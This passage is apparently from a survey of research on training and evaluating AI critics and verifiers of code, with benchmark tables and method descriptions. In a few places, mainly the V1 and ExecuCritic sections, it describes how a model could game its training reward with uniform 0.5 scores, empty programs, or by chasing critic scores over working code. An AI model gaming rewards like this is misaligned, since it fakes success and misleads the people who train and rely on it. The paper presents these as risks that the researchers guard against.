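The second stage uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several outputs for the same input. The critic writes eight critiques of one program, and the generator revises the program once for each. A critique's reward $R_i$ is 1 if its revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. Its advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

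$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two of the eight revisions pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the two successful critiques get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program. *Critique-RL* describes a similar division of labor, with a first stage that rewards verdicts and a second that rewards successful revisions.

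Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests (hard competition problems), LiveCodeBench (recent competition problems) and MBPP+ (short, basic Python tasks). The bugs were the generator's own mistakes. The table gives the percentage of final programs that passed.

| Generator and critic | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder alone | 7.88 | 30.54 | 77.83 |
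| with untrained Qwen critic, one round | 8.36 | 32.14 | 77.83 |
| with GPT-4o as critic, one round | 10.67 | 32.32 | 77.46 |
| with CTRL critic, one round | 11.76 | 33.21 | 78.84 |
| with CTRL critic, five rounds | 16.24 | 33.39 | 78.68 |
| GPT-4o alone | 20.61 | 32.32 | 77.67 |
| with untrained Qwen critic, one round | 20.24 | 35.36 | 76.67 |
| with CTRL critic, one round | 23.03 | 33.39 | 77.83 |
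| with CTRL critic, five rounds | 25.45 | 34.11 | 77.94 |

The paper's abstract reports relative improvements of up to 106.1%. That figure comes from CodeContests, where the score rose from 7.88% to 16.24% after five rounds, a gain of 8.4 percentage points from a very low baseline. The gains were 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.9 points on MBPP+.

Training made the critiques more helpful and less harmful. After one round on CodeContests, the generator repaired 5.1% of the wrong programs with the trained critic, compared with 2.5% with the untrained one. It broke 11% of the correct programs, compared with 23%. The extra repairs account for about 70% of the trained critic's advantage in pass rate. The trained critic brought the pass rate to 11.76%, the same as an untrained critic that could see the test results.

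The trained critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger writer than the critic's base model, on CodeContests. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o improved more with the untrained Qwen critic than with the trained one.

The CodeContests result is inconclusive evidence that a model can find bugs in programs it could not have written, because a critique can also contain a solution. The prompt forbids direct solutions, yet one published critique lays out a five-step algorithm and names the data structure to use. The critic had also trained on thousands of extra problems by then, and Xie and colleagues do not report how many of the test problems it could solve by itself.

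### The critique or the second attempt

A revision is also another try at the problem. Replacing every program with a fresh one would leave CTRL's average pass rate at 7.88%, so the gain requires keeping correct programs and replacing wrong ones. The critic could make this happen just by correctly identifying which programs are wrong, even if none of its comments helped fix them.

The natural control would keep the trained critic's verdicts, discard its comments, and have the generator write a new program from scratch whenever the verdict is "incorrect". Xie and colleagues don't report this test. They compare critiques with independent attempts only in a simulation, in which they assume that a fresh attempt succeeds 10% of the time, a weak critic repairs 15% of wrong programs and a strong critic repairs 30%. The repair rate in their real experiment was 5.1%. Fresh attempts might do no better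 on those problems, since the ones the generator fails the first time are harder, but the simulation can't show whether this is true.

The trained critic seems to work partly by prompting the generator to start over. Revisions made with it were less similar to the original programs than those made with the untrained critic (0.31 versus 0.48, where 1 means identical code). Its first training stage had also taught it to ask for a restart when a program failed every test. Training still helped, because the untrained critic achieved much less in one round even though the generator got the same number of attempts.

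Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran the missing kind of baseline on small models, though without a trained critic. When a program failed its tests, the model got up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

- the original problem again, with no mention of the failed program;
- the failed program and a bare notice that it was wrong;
- the failed program and the failing input, expected output and actual output;
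- the same test report, plus an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the MBPP+ problems when it started afresh, and 68.8% in each of the three conditions that showed it the failed program. With 3 billion parameters, the model solved 77.8% when it started afresh and 73.5% when it saw the test report. With 7 billion, the differences were too small to be meaningful. The test report did not do measurably better than the bare notice at any model size.

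Verma attributes the loss to anchoring. A model that sees its failed program tends to return nearly the same one, which happened in 33–68% of retries, compared with 2–14% of fresh attempts. The test report seems to help the smallest model by 12.2 points when the baseline is a single attempt, but the model scores 6.1 points lower with the report than with eight fresh attempts.

An older comparison supports the same conclusion. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023) compares repair with independent attempts, using the same number of samples for each, on models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It concludes that variety among the first programs matters more than variety among the repairs.

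These results mean that a gain over a single attempt is poor evidence that a critique's content helped, but they do not refute CTRL. Verma's models were far smaller, the tasks were easy, and the tests decided when to stop in every condition, so an accurate verdict from the critic could not help. The penalty also shrank as the first attempts got better. A trained critic that prompts large rewrites may avoid anchoring altogether.

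In *SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the critic lists what the program must do, where the draft falls short and which edge cases to check. Its training reward depends partly on how much the revision's test score improves on the draft's. The coding model solved 36 of 175 LiveCodeBench problems alone, 64 with the untrained critic and 69 with the trained one, so 28 of the 33 extra problems came without critic training. The baselines do not include fresh attempts by the coding model, which would show how many of the extra problems needed a critique.

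### Critique-Coder: practice at judging as practice at writing

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Critique-Coder* whether learning to judge programs makes a model better at writing them. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two small models that reason at length before answering, on a mix of two exercises.

In the writing exercise, the model gets a problem and writes a program. Its reward is the share of tests that the program passes. In the judging exercise, the model gets a problem and somebody else's program, writes a critique, and ends with "True" or "False". The reward is 1 if this verdict matches the label from the tests and 0 otherwise. It does not depend on whether the critique names the bug.

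The training set had 23,069 problems. A different model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, wrote the programs to be judged. It solved only 32% of the problems, while Qwen3-4B solved 44%, so Qwen3-4B was not simply copying a better programmer. In the main experiment, the researchers turned 20% of the problems into judging exercises and trained on the whole mixture with GRPO. They compared the result with a model trained only to write programs.

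The mixture scored slightly higher than writing practice alone. For the 4B model, the average over several coding benchmarks was 44.8 before training, 45.7 after writing practice alone and 47.2 after the mixture. For the 8B model, the three scores were 48.0, 49.8 and 51.5. The researchers also tried other ratios with the 4B model, keeping the total amount of data fixed.

| Share of judging exercises | Average score | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
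|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (writing only) | 45.7 | 56.6 | 23.0 |
| 20% | 47.2 | 59.0 | 23.0 |
| 50% | 46.2 | 56.0 | 22.3 |
| 100% (judging only) | 44.5 | 56.6 | 17.6 |

The judging-only model is the clearest test of transfer because it was never trained to write programs. On LiveCodeBench it scored 56.6, up from 54.2 before training and level with the model trained only to write programs. On BigCodeBench-Hard, whose tasks have long instructions and require many library calls, it fell from 20.9 to 17.6. Some skill transferred, but training only on judging seems to weaken a model's ability to write complete programs. The LiveCodeBench scores deserve some caution because the researchers also used that benchmark to choose which version of each model to keep.

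Ruan and colleagues then had the trained 4B model write ten programs per problem, judge each one 64 times and submit the program with the most "True" verdicts. This did not improve its score, so although training had made the model better at writing programs, its verdicts did not help it choose among them, at least when it judged one program at a time. The researchers suggest that practice at judging helps the model reason more carefully before it answers, not check a finished answer. The trained model did reason for longer before writing its program, which fits that explanation.

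*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found stronger transfer with a different exercise, in which a model compared two of its own programs and scored both. For each training problem, the control model wrote eight programs, while the other model wrote four and made four comparisons. The model that also made comparisons had a single-attempt score 2.9 and 2.7 points higher on two versions of LiveCodeBench and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests.

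A model could exploit this set-up in two ways. It could score every program 0.5 and never be badly wrong, so the researchers rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the truth. It could also write empty programs, which are easy to recognize as wrong, so they used only pairs with at least one correct program.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner version of the experiment in mathematics. They trained three small models either only to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions. The models trained to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. Average accuracy was 21.7% with judging practice and 20.2% with solving practice for the smallest model, and 38.4% and 38.9% for the largest. Solving practice barely changed the smallest model's accuracy at judging solutions, lowered the middle model's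 from 59.8% to 55.2%, and raised the largest model's by 4.4 points.

Judging-only training thus did better in mathematics than in Critique-Coder. One possible reason is that Chen's models judged their own latest solutions, while Ruan's judged a fixed collection from another model. Singh and colleagues tested part of this explanation for code, and their model became a better judge when trained on programs it had just written than on a fixed set it had written before training. Another possible reason is that mathematical answers are shorter than programs, so a model that stops practicing writing them has less to forget.

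In code too, some skill transfers from writing to checking. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained an agent to repair software and to write tests that reject bad repairs. When they rewarded only correct repairs, the agent's tests still improved about a third as much as with the full reward.

### ExecuCritic: a critic that counts only when it agrees with the tests

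Ordinary training on test results gives a long program a single pass or fail. A critic could give a finer score, but a coding model trained on those scores may learn to earn high scores instead of writing working code. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) limits this risk by adjusting the critic's influence separately for each problem.

The coder and the critic share a base model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiment, whose weights stay frozen. Each has its own small set of additional weights. The coder writes eight programs for a problem, and a sandbox runs them. The critic reads the problem and each program, writes a short critique and gives a probability that the program passes. The coder then trains on the advantage

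$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i,$$

where $A_i$ is the usual GRPO advantage from the tests, $S_i$ is the critic's score on the same standardized scale, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The factor $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for this group of programs. It is near 1 when the critic ranks passing programs above failing ones, and near 0 when its ranking is uninformative.

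If the first two of four programs pass, the tests alone give the four programs advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the critic's probabilities are 0.9, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, it ranks the third program, which fails, above the second, which passes, and $\rho$ is 0.45. The combined advantages are about 1.26, 1.00, −0.91 and −1.35. The critic has separated the two passing programs from each other, and the two failing ones, but both passing programs still have higher advantages than the failing ones. If its ranking had been useless, the advantages would have stayed at 1, 1, −1 and −1.

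The critic trains on the same programs with three objectives. It must predict the test result, score passing programs at least 0.2 above failing ones, and name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong library call. The first objective does the most to calibrate its probabilities, since $\rho$ measures only their order. The average gap between predicted and actual pass rates was 0.06 for the trained critic, compared with 0.21 for a prompted one.

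Cao and He trained on contest problems and repository repairs. They tested on six sets of programming problems, including LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, and on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from open-source projects. The table shows the percentage solved by the full system and by versions that lack one part.

| Version | Six programming benchmarks | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Coder trained on test results, no critic | 44.9 | 14.6 |
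| Full ExecuCritic | 48.3 | 18.3 |
| Critic's score left out of the coder's training | 45.2 | 15.0 |
| Critic always trusted fully ($\rho = 1$) | 46.0 | 15.8 |
| Critic trained first, coder afterwards | 46.2 | 15.9 |
| No margin between passing and failing programs | 46.3 | 16.1 |
| No training on failure types | 46.7 | 16.4 |
| Separate base models | 46.9 | 16.7 |
| One round of revision instead of three | 46.9 | 16.8 |

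The critic's score in the coder's training matters most. Relying on that score unconditionally loses 2.3 of the 3.4 points that the full system gains on the programming benchmarks. The losses from individual changes to the system add up to far more than 3.4 points, so they can't be read as separate contributions.

The programming scores that the paper calls pass@1 come from several attempts per problem. At test time the coder writes eight programs, the critic ranks them and the sandbox runs the top three. If none passes, the coder tries again with a critique, for up to three rounds. The 48.3% score took an average of 7.5 sandbox runs per problem. The paper defines its sandbox check as passing the hidden tests. If the test-time loop uses those same tests, the answers are selected partly with the tests used to grade them.

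ExecuCritic provides little evidence about transfer because the shared base model never changes. What the critic learns can reach the coder only through the advantages in training and the critiques at test time. The results support the narrower conclusion that a critic's predictions can make test results a more informative reward.

### What the critic inherits from the tests

All three systems treat a program as correct if it passes the tests. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that such labels measure agreement with a benchmark's tests. The same applies to *SWE-Critix* (2026), which gives a critic of coding agents +1 when its verdict matches the unit test results and −1 when it doesn't.

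Critique-Coder's labels are looser still. Some tests ran so long that correct programs timed out, so Ruan and colleagues labeled a program correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. The faulty bracket-counting function passes seven of its first eight tests, so it would count as correct on those eight. A critic that spotted the bug and answered "False" would get no reward. The researchers had also removed tests longer than 200 tokens to save time, and it often takes a long input to expose a slow program.

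CTRL's reward has a different weakness, which one of its published critiques illustrates. The task is to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most *k* zeros or at most *k* ones. The program counts each group and adds the totals, so it double-counts substrings that satisfy both conditions. For the string `0` with *k* = 1, it returns 2 instead of 1. The critic correctly mentions the overlap but wrongly claims that the program misses some substrings. It then recommends checking all substrings with nested loops, although subtracting the overlap would have kept the program fast.

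If the generator follows that advice and the tests use short strings, the revision passes and the critique earns full reward despite its false complaint. If the tests use long strings, the revision may time out. On LiveCodeBench, the share of programs that timed out rose from 10.5% without a critic to 16.6% with CTRL's critic, although the pass rate also rose. OpenAI's contractors counted individual false complaints in CriticGPT's critiques. CTRL's evaluation does not include such a count, so the precision of its critic's individual comments is unknown.

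ExecuCritic's safeguard ties the critic to the tests even more closely. If the critic gives a low score to a program with a real bug that the tests miss, its ranking differs from the test results, $\rho$ falls, and its scores count for less in the coder's training. The critic's training then teaches it to predict that such programs will pass.

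## Judging a program right or wrong by reading it

Most models that review code have had no special training as critics. The simplest way to test one is to give it a task and a program and ask whether the program is correct, without letting it run any code. Models from 2023 tended to accept wrong programs, while several models from 2024 and 2025 rejected a large share of correct ones. The strongest models of 2026 judge contest programs much more accurately, but few studies also measure how well the same model writes programs.

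### Wrong programs that look right

Gu and colleagues ran an early and unusually thorough version of the test. They collected wrong programs from open coding models and kept those that were not obviously broken, which they call counterfeits. On HumanEval, a counterfeit had to pass at least 10% of an enlarged set of tests. On LeetCode, a set of job-interview practice problems, it had to return a wrong answer rather than crash or time out. Each problem contributed five correct programs and five counterfeits, so guessing scores 50%.

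CodeLlama 34B, DeepSeek-Coder 33B and GPT-3.5 judged programs correctly about 60% of the time on HumanEval and on ODEX, a set of tasks that use Python libraries. They did much better on the correct programs than on the counterfeits because they tended to accept any program. GPT-4 reached about 80% and did not have this tendency.

A second experiment suggests why the weaker models accepted so many programs. The researchers removed the task description, showed the model only a program and an input, and asked what the program would return. Models did best on correct programs and on inputs that a counterfeit handled correctly. On inputs where the counterfeit failed, they did much worse, and models other than GPT-4 often answered with the output of a correct program. Some did this more often than they gave the counterfeit's actual output. They seem to have guessed what the code was for and then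 predicted what it ought to return, as someone skimming the bracket-counting function might expect False for `><`.

Seeing a counterfeit also helped the models little when they had to fix it and knew only that it was wrong. On 35 of 81 HumanEval problems, DeepSeek-Coder did better at repairing its own programs than at writing new ones. In the other settings, a fresh attempt was more likely to succeed on a strong majority of problems. The anchoring that Verma later measured may explain part of this.

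Gu and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's pass@1 on a problem and how accurately it judged programs for that problem. Pass@1 was only modestly related to how well the model predicted outputs and repaired programs. The study's design probably weakens these relations somewhat, because it drops problems that the model that wrote the programs nearly always or nearly never solved. Still, the result counts against the idea that knowing how to write a program is enough to recognize a wrong one.

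Counterfeits from stronger models were no harder to judge than those from weaker models. But the researchers had already filtered out blatant errors, which weaker models presumably make more often, so this result doesn't show that stronger models' errors are as easy to spot overall.

### Correct programs that models reject

Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, found the opposite error, in which models reject correct code. They showed three models the correct solutions from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a small collection of algorithms with known defects and their corrections. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions when the prompt asked only for a yes or no, 22.0% when it also asked for an explanation, and 11.0% when it asked for a fix as well. The declines were smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet,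 from 78.0% to 67.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 59.1% to 53.0%.

A model that accepted every program would score 100% on this test, so the test can't show whether a strict model is also good at catching bugs. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) therefore paired each correct program with a faulty version and tested five models on more than 1,400 programs. The table shows their HumanEval results for the shortest and longest prompts. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the two error rates.

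| Model | Verdict only: faulty accepted | Verdict only: correct rejected | Balanced accuracy | With explanation and fix: faulty accepted | With explanation and fix: correct rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.4% | 26.2% | 86% | 0.0% | 73.2% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.4% | 26.2% | 86% | 0.6% | 36.0% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.5% | 25.6% | 83% | 5.5% | 34.1% | 80% |
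| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 6.7% | 35.9% | 79% | 4.9% | 48.8% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.1% | 57.3% | 63% | 6.1% | 84.1% | 55% |

The longer prompt made every model stricter but worse at judging programs. With it, GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs, down from four, but rejected 77 more correct ones.

The order of the steps may be part of the cause. With the long prompt, the model gives its verdict first, and adds an explanation and a fix only if the verdict is "no". The model therefore can't use its explanation to reach the verdict, and it may treat the request for a fix as a hint that something is broken. In their earlier study, Jin and Chen also tried a prompt that made the model describe what the task required and what the code did, then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions. But this test had no faulty programs either, so the prompt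 may have just made the model more likely to accept any program.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 mistaken rejections by the reason the model gave. In 48%, the model claimed the algorithm was wrong, often without giving an input that would prove it. In 14% it cited a requirement that wasn't in the task, in 13% it reported a nonexistent boundary error, such as `<` in place of `≤`, and in 12% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the "added" requirements may be reasonable readings of a vague task, which would make the benchmark's label stricter than the description justifies.

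Several differences between the studies could explain why Gu's models accepted too much and Jin and Chen's rejected too much. Gu's wrong programs were plausible attempts by models, and most had already passed some check, whereas Jin and Chen's faulty programs came from collections of known or deliberately inserted bugs, which may be easier to catch. Gu's models reasoned before giving a verdict. The two studies also used mostly different models, and GPT-4, the strongest in the older study, no longer tended to accept too much.

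The score also depends on the mix of programs. At the error rates in the table's first row, GPT-4o would be right 74% of the time on a set of only correct programs and 98% of the time on a set of only faulty ones. Small changes in set-up also affect the results. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct HumanEval solutions in the 2025 study and 26.2% in the 2026 study.

### The same model as writer and judge

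Neither group of researchers set out to compare how well a model judges programs with how well it writes them. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) reports results on both tasks for two open models. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, for problems from LiveCodeBench and from BigCodeBench, which relies heavily on libraries. The researchers removed duplicates and a few unusable programs, and each model then judged its own remaining programs. They report the share of programs that passed the tests, the share the model accepted and the model's balanced accuracy. The two middle columns of the table follow from those figures.

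| Model and benchmark | Programs that are correct | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, LiveCodeBench | 55.3% | 80% | 69% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, BigCodeBench | 40.2% | 82% | 35% | 58.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, LiveCodeBench | 80.4% | 50% | 76% | 62.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, BigCodeBench | 45.8% | 55% | 68% | 61.7% |

On LiveCodeBench, gpt-oss-20b writes correct programs more often than Qwen3-Coder but judges its own programs less accurately. It rejects half of its correct programs, so its verdicts are right only 55% of the time, while accepting every program would be right 80% of the time. Qwen3-Coder's verdicts are right 75% of the time, compared with 55% if it accepted every program. On BigCodeBench, however, Qwen3-Coder accepts about two thirds of its incorrect programs. Whether a model tends to reject correct programs or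 accept incorrect ones thus depends on both the model and the kind of task.

This comparison favors writing. A model judging a program had to answer in one word, without reasoning, while a model writing one could use as many words as the program needed. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction lowers the accuracy of gpt-oss, which normally reasons before it answers. The results therefore measure a model's immediate judgment of its code, not the best judgment it could give.

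Campos and colleagues also looked at the probability the model assigned to "yes", which contains more information than the verdict alone. Across Python, C++ and Java versions of the LiveCodeBench problems, Qwen3-Coder gave a correct program a higher probability than a wrong one about 76% of the time. When both programs attempted the same problem, this fell to 63%. Much of the apparent skill therefore came from recognizing problems that the model tends to fail, which doesn't help in choosing between two solutions to the same problem. Saunders and colleagues had warned of this effect when explaining their preference for best-of-n selection over plain accuracy.

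The result also fits Gu's finding about difficulty. A model can detect that a problem is hard and reject more solutions to it without getting better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Every problem in Gu's sets had equal numbers of both, so detecting difficulty couldn't raise the score.

### Stronger models on contest problems

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, tested newer models on 900 C++ programs that five models and five human programmers had written for the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. One third were correct, so rejecting every program would score 67%. The incorrect programs ranged from near-total failures to near misses.

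Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly judged 94.8% of the programs for the easier divisions and 82.4% for the harder ones, where the best of the nine models reached 90.8%. Size and training mattered a great deal, since Qwen3.6-35B scored 66.4% on the easier divisions and 64.6% on the harder ones, no better than rejecting every program. The programs came from ten writers, so these scores can't be compared with any one model's accuracy at writing programs.

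Deng and colleagues also used a benchmark containing only faulty human submissions to a contest site. The harder part consists of 1,046 programs that passed the site's standard tests but failed on an input another user later found. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 76% of these, while Qwen3.6-35B, a much worse judge, rejected 88%. Neither figure means much without the false-alarm rate on comparable correct code, though the Opus result suggests that a strong critic can catch many bugs that good tests miss.

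### Choosing among agents' repairs

In professional software, a reviewer usually judges a change to a large code base. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real issues from open-source projects, and a coding agent solves one by producing a patch (a set of edits) that passes the project's hidden tests. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among three finished attempts at each issue. MiniMax M2.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had written one attempt each, and all three are newer than the model that judged them.

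When a judge gives each attempt a whole-number score, it often produces ties. Kwok and colleagues avoid them by using the probabilities behind the score. Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1, and another a 5 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4. An ordinary judge reports 5 for both. The expected scores are 4.9 and 4.6, so the first attempt wins. In general, each reading of an attempt yields the expected score

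$$s = \sum_{g=1}^{G} g\,p(g),$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability of score $g$ on a scale from 1 to $G$. The attempt's final score is the average of $s$ over several criteria and several repetitions. The main experiments use a 20-point scale, eight repetitions and three criteria: whether the attempt meets the requirements, whether its output has the expected form, and whether its logs are free of signs of failure. The judge sees two attempts at a time, and the attempt with the best record over a series of such comparisons wins.

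In one comparison, two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its result. One checked the new query's output against the original's on the real database. The other didn't, and its query was wrong. Over 100 repetitions on a five-point scale, the ordinary judge scored the attempts as tied 88 times and rated the right one higher 12 times. With expected scores on the 20-point scale, it rated the right attempt higher 77 times and the wrong one higher 23 times. Much of the gain came from replacing ties with decisions, some of which were wrong.

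On SWE-bench Verified, the three writers solved 76.1% of the issues on average. A perfect chooser would have reached 84.4%, and the model reached 78.2%. It therefore captured

$$\frac{78.2-76.1}{84.4-76.1}=\frac{2.1}{8.3}\approx 25\%$$

of the available gain. Always taking the attempt from Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the three writers, would have scored 76.8%, so the chooser's practical advantage was seven issues out of 500. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 and raised the score from 83.1% to 86.5%. That is 38% of the gain available to a perfect chooser, which would have reached 92.1%.

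The judge ran nothing itself, but it saw the whole record of each attempt, including the commands the agent had run and their output. In the database example, the best evidence was that one agent had tested its work and the other had not. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model can judge a patch alone. They also compare Gemini 2.5 Flash's skill at judging code with other models' skill at writing it, rather than with its own.

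### Predicting test results from the code

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked an agent to judge whether two patches for the same bug would have the same test results. The agent could search and read the whole repository, including the test code, but couldn't run the project or its tests.

The researchers compared a plain prompt with a template that the agent had to fill in. The template asks what each patch changes, what each test would do under each patch and why, and, if the patches differ, which test shows it. In one case from Django, a web framework, both patches were meant to print a year as two digits. One of them used this line:

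```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]
```

With the plain prompt, the agent assumed `format` was Python's built-in function and called the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the name and found the file defined its own `format`, which expects a date and fails when given a number. The agent's mistake with the plain prompt resembles the one Gu's models made when they predicted what a program ought to do.

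On 170 pairs chosen to be hard, the template raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the agent took nearly three times as many steps. The reported rates imply that 100 of the pairs were equivalent and 70 were not, so always answering "equivalent" would have scored 59%. Most of the improvement was on the equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78% to 93%. On the other pairs it rose from 78.6% to 82.9%, so the agent using the template still missed about one real difference in six.

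A second experiment came closer to judging a single program. The agent compared a patch written by another agent, which used Gemini 3 Pro, with the project's own correct patch. Half of the 200 patches were wrong. Opus 4.5 was right on 93.0% with the template, 87.0% when it explored the repository without the template, and 86.0% when it saw only the issue and the two patches. A simple measure of text similarity between the two patches scored 73%, although the researchers had picked its threshold on the same data.

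The 93% depends on information that a reviewer of new code rarely has. The agent knew what a correct patch looked like and which tests would be used to judge the code, so it had to predict the results of known tests rather than discover an unknown bug. It still sometimes erred by assuming what a function did without tracing it, guessing the behavior of outside libraries from their names, or dismissing a real difference as harmless. Ugare and Chandra also warn that the models may have seen some of these projects' fixes in training, which would inflate the absolute scores more than the comparison between prompts.

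### Whether models overlook their own mistakes

The usual argument for having a different model review a program is that the model that wrote it may repeat its own misreading of the task. Gu and colleagues tested this by having each model judge programs from several others. They found no sign that models did worse on their own counterfeits, since the other models misjudged those programs about as often.

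In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. The reviewer read the problem and a draft without running any code, then returned either the draft unchanged or a revised program. The table shows how many problems were solved and how many drafts the reviewer fixed or broke.

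| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

If each model missed its own errors, Claude should have been the better reviewer of GPT-5.5's programs, and GPT-5.5 the better reviewer of Claude's. Claude fixed more of GPT-5.5's 33 failures than GPT-5.5 did, but the two models fixed equally many of Claude's ten, and GPT-5.5 broke far more of Claude's working programs than Claude did. Claude, the stronger writer, was the better reviewer of both sets of programs, so skill seems to have mattered more than whether the reviewer had written the code.

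As with CTRL's revisions, some fixes may be new solutions rather than repairs of bugs the reviewer found. Claude solved more problems by writing from scratch than by revising GPT-5.5's drafts, and the experiment has no condition in which GPT-5.5 simply makes a second attempt. At least one fix only removed formatting marks that had kept the evaluator from reading the program. The prompt also required a complete program every time, which may have led GPT-5.5 to rewrite drafts it should have left alone.

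*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. It cites earlier work showing that models favor their own text when they rate it, and reports an experiment in which different models caught partly different errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces (ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors. A fresh session of the same model and a session of GPT-5.4 reviewed them, and their F1 scores did not differ significantly. Of the errors that either reviewer found, both found 41%, compared with 52% for two sessions of the same model. One review from each model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

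This result is weaker than it looks. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the more thorough reviewer. The errors were planted, so the experiment can't show whether Claude overlooks its own mistakes. Song also excluded one run of same-model reviews because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that saved them. The remaining same-model records contain no raw output to check.

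Different models may share many blind spots. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and more accurate models made more similar errors. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a similar overlap in pull request review, where five models mostly detected the same bugs and a second reviewer mainly added false alarms.

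## Finding an input that makes a wrong program fail

In Deng and colleagues' October 2026 test, Qwen3.6-35B rejected more faulty contest programs than Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers also asked each model for an input that would make a rejected program fail. Opus supplied a working input for 67% of the 1,046 programs, and Qwen for only 11%.

An input that makes the program fail is stronger evidence of a bug than a model's verdict, because a computer can check it by running the program, without anyone having to trust the model or grade its explanation. A working counterexample doesn't prove that the model understood the bug, but the two usually occur together. Three competitive programmers audited 400 written diagnoses by ARBITER, a model that Deng and colleagues trained for this task. The model's counterexample worked in 72% of the cases where its diagnosis was correct and in 10% of those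 where it was wrong or empty.

### How to check a counterexample

The model normally writes a short script that prints the input, because a useful input may contain a million numbers. The check then has three steps:

1. A validator, which is a program that encodes the limits in the problem statement, confirms that the input is legal.
2. A reference solution runs on the input and supplies the right output.
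3. The suspect program runs on the same input. The counterexample succeeds if the program gives a different output or, in some benchmarks, if it crashes or runs too long.

Problems with several right answers need another program, a checker, to decide whether an output is acceptable. In every case the model supplies only the input, which is easier than writing a full unit test with an expected output.

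Without the first step, an illegal input could make a correct program look wrong. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public dataset. The problem allows at most 100,000 friendships in a social network, but the dataset's validator accepted about two million, so a program fast enough for the stated limit could time out. Another validator rejected the value zero, which the problem allowed, so a program that failed only at zero would go undetected.

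Models can write validators too. In *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, October 2025), a model writes 10 legal inputs, 30 inputs that narrowly break a rule, and three candidate validators. The system keeps the validator that sorts the most inputs correctly. Zhou and colleagues also found that the tests in four public datasets rejected between 26% and 46% of officially correct programs, and they say invalid inputs were often the cause.

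The reference solution can also be wrong. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard at the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese contest site where users try to break each other's accepted programs. When an attack succeeds, the site reruns every accepted program for that problem on the new input. If the official solution fails, usually along with most of the others, the administrators investigate the input or the problem itself.

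### REFUTE: 324 wrong programs to break

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, February 2025) used this kind of check to build the REFUTE benchmark. It contains 324 problems from Codeforces, a large contest site, each with one wrong submission.

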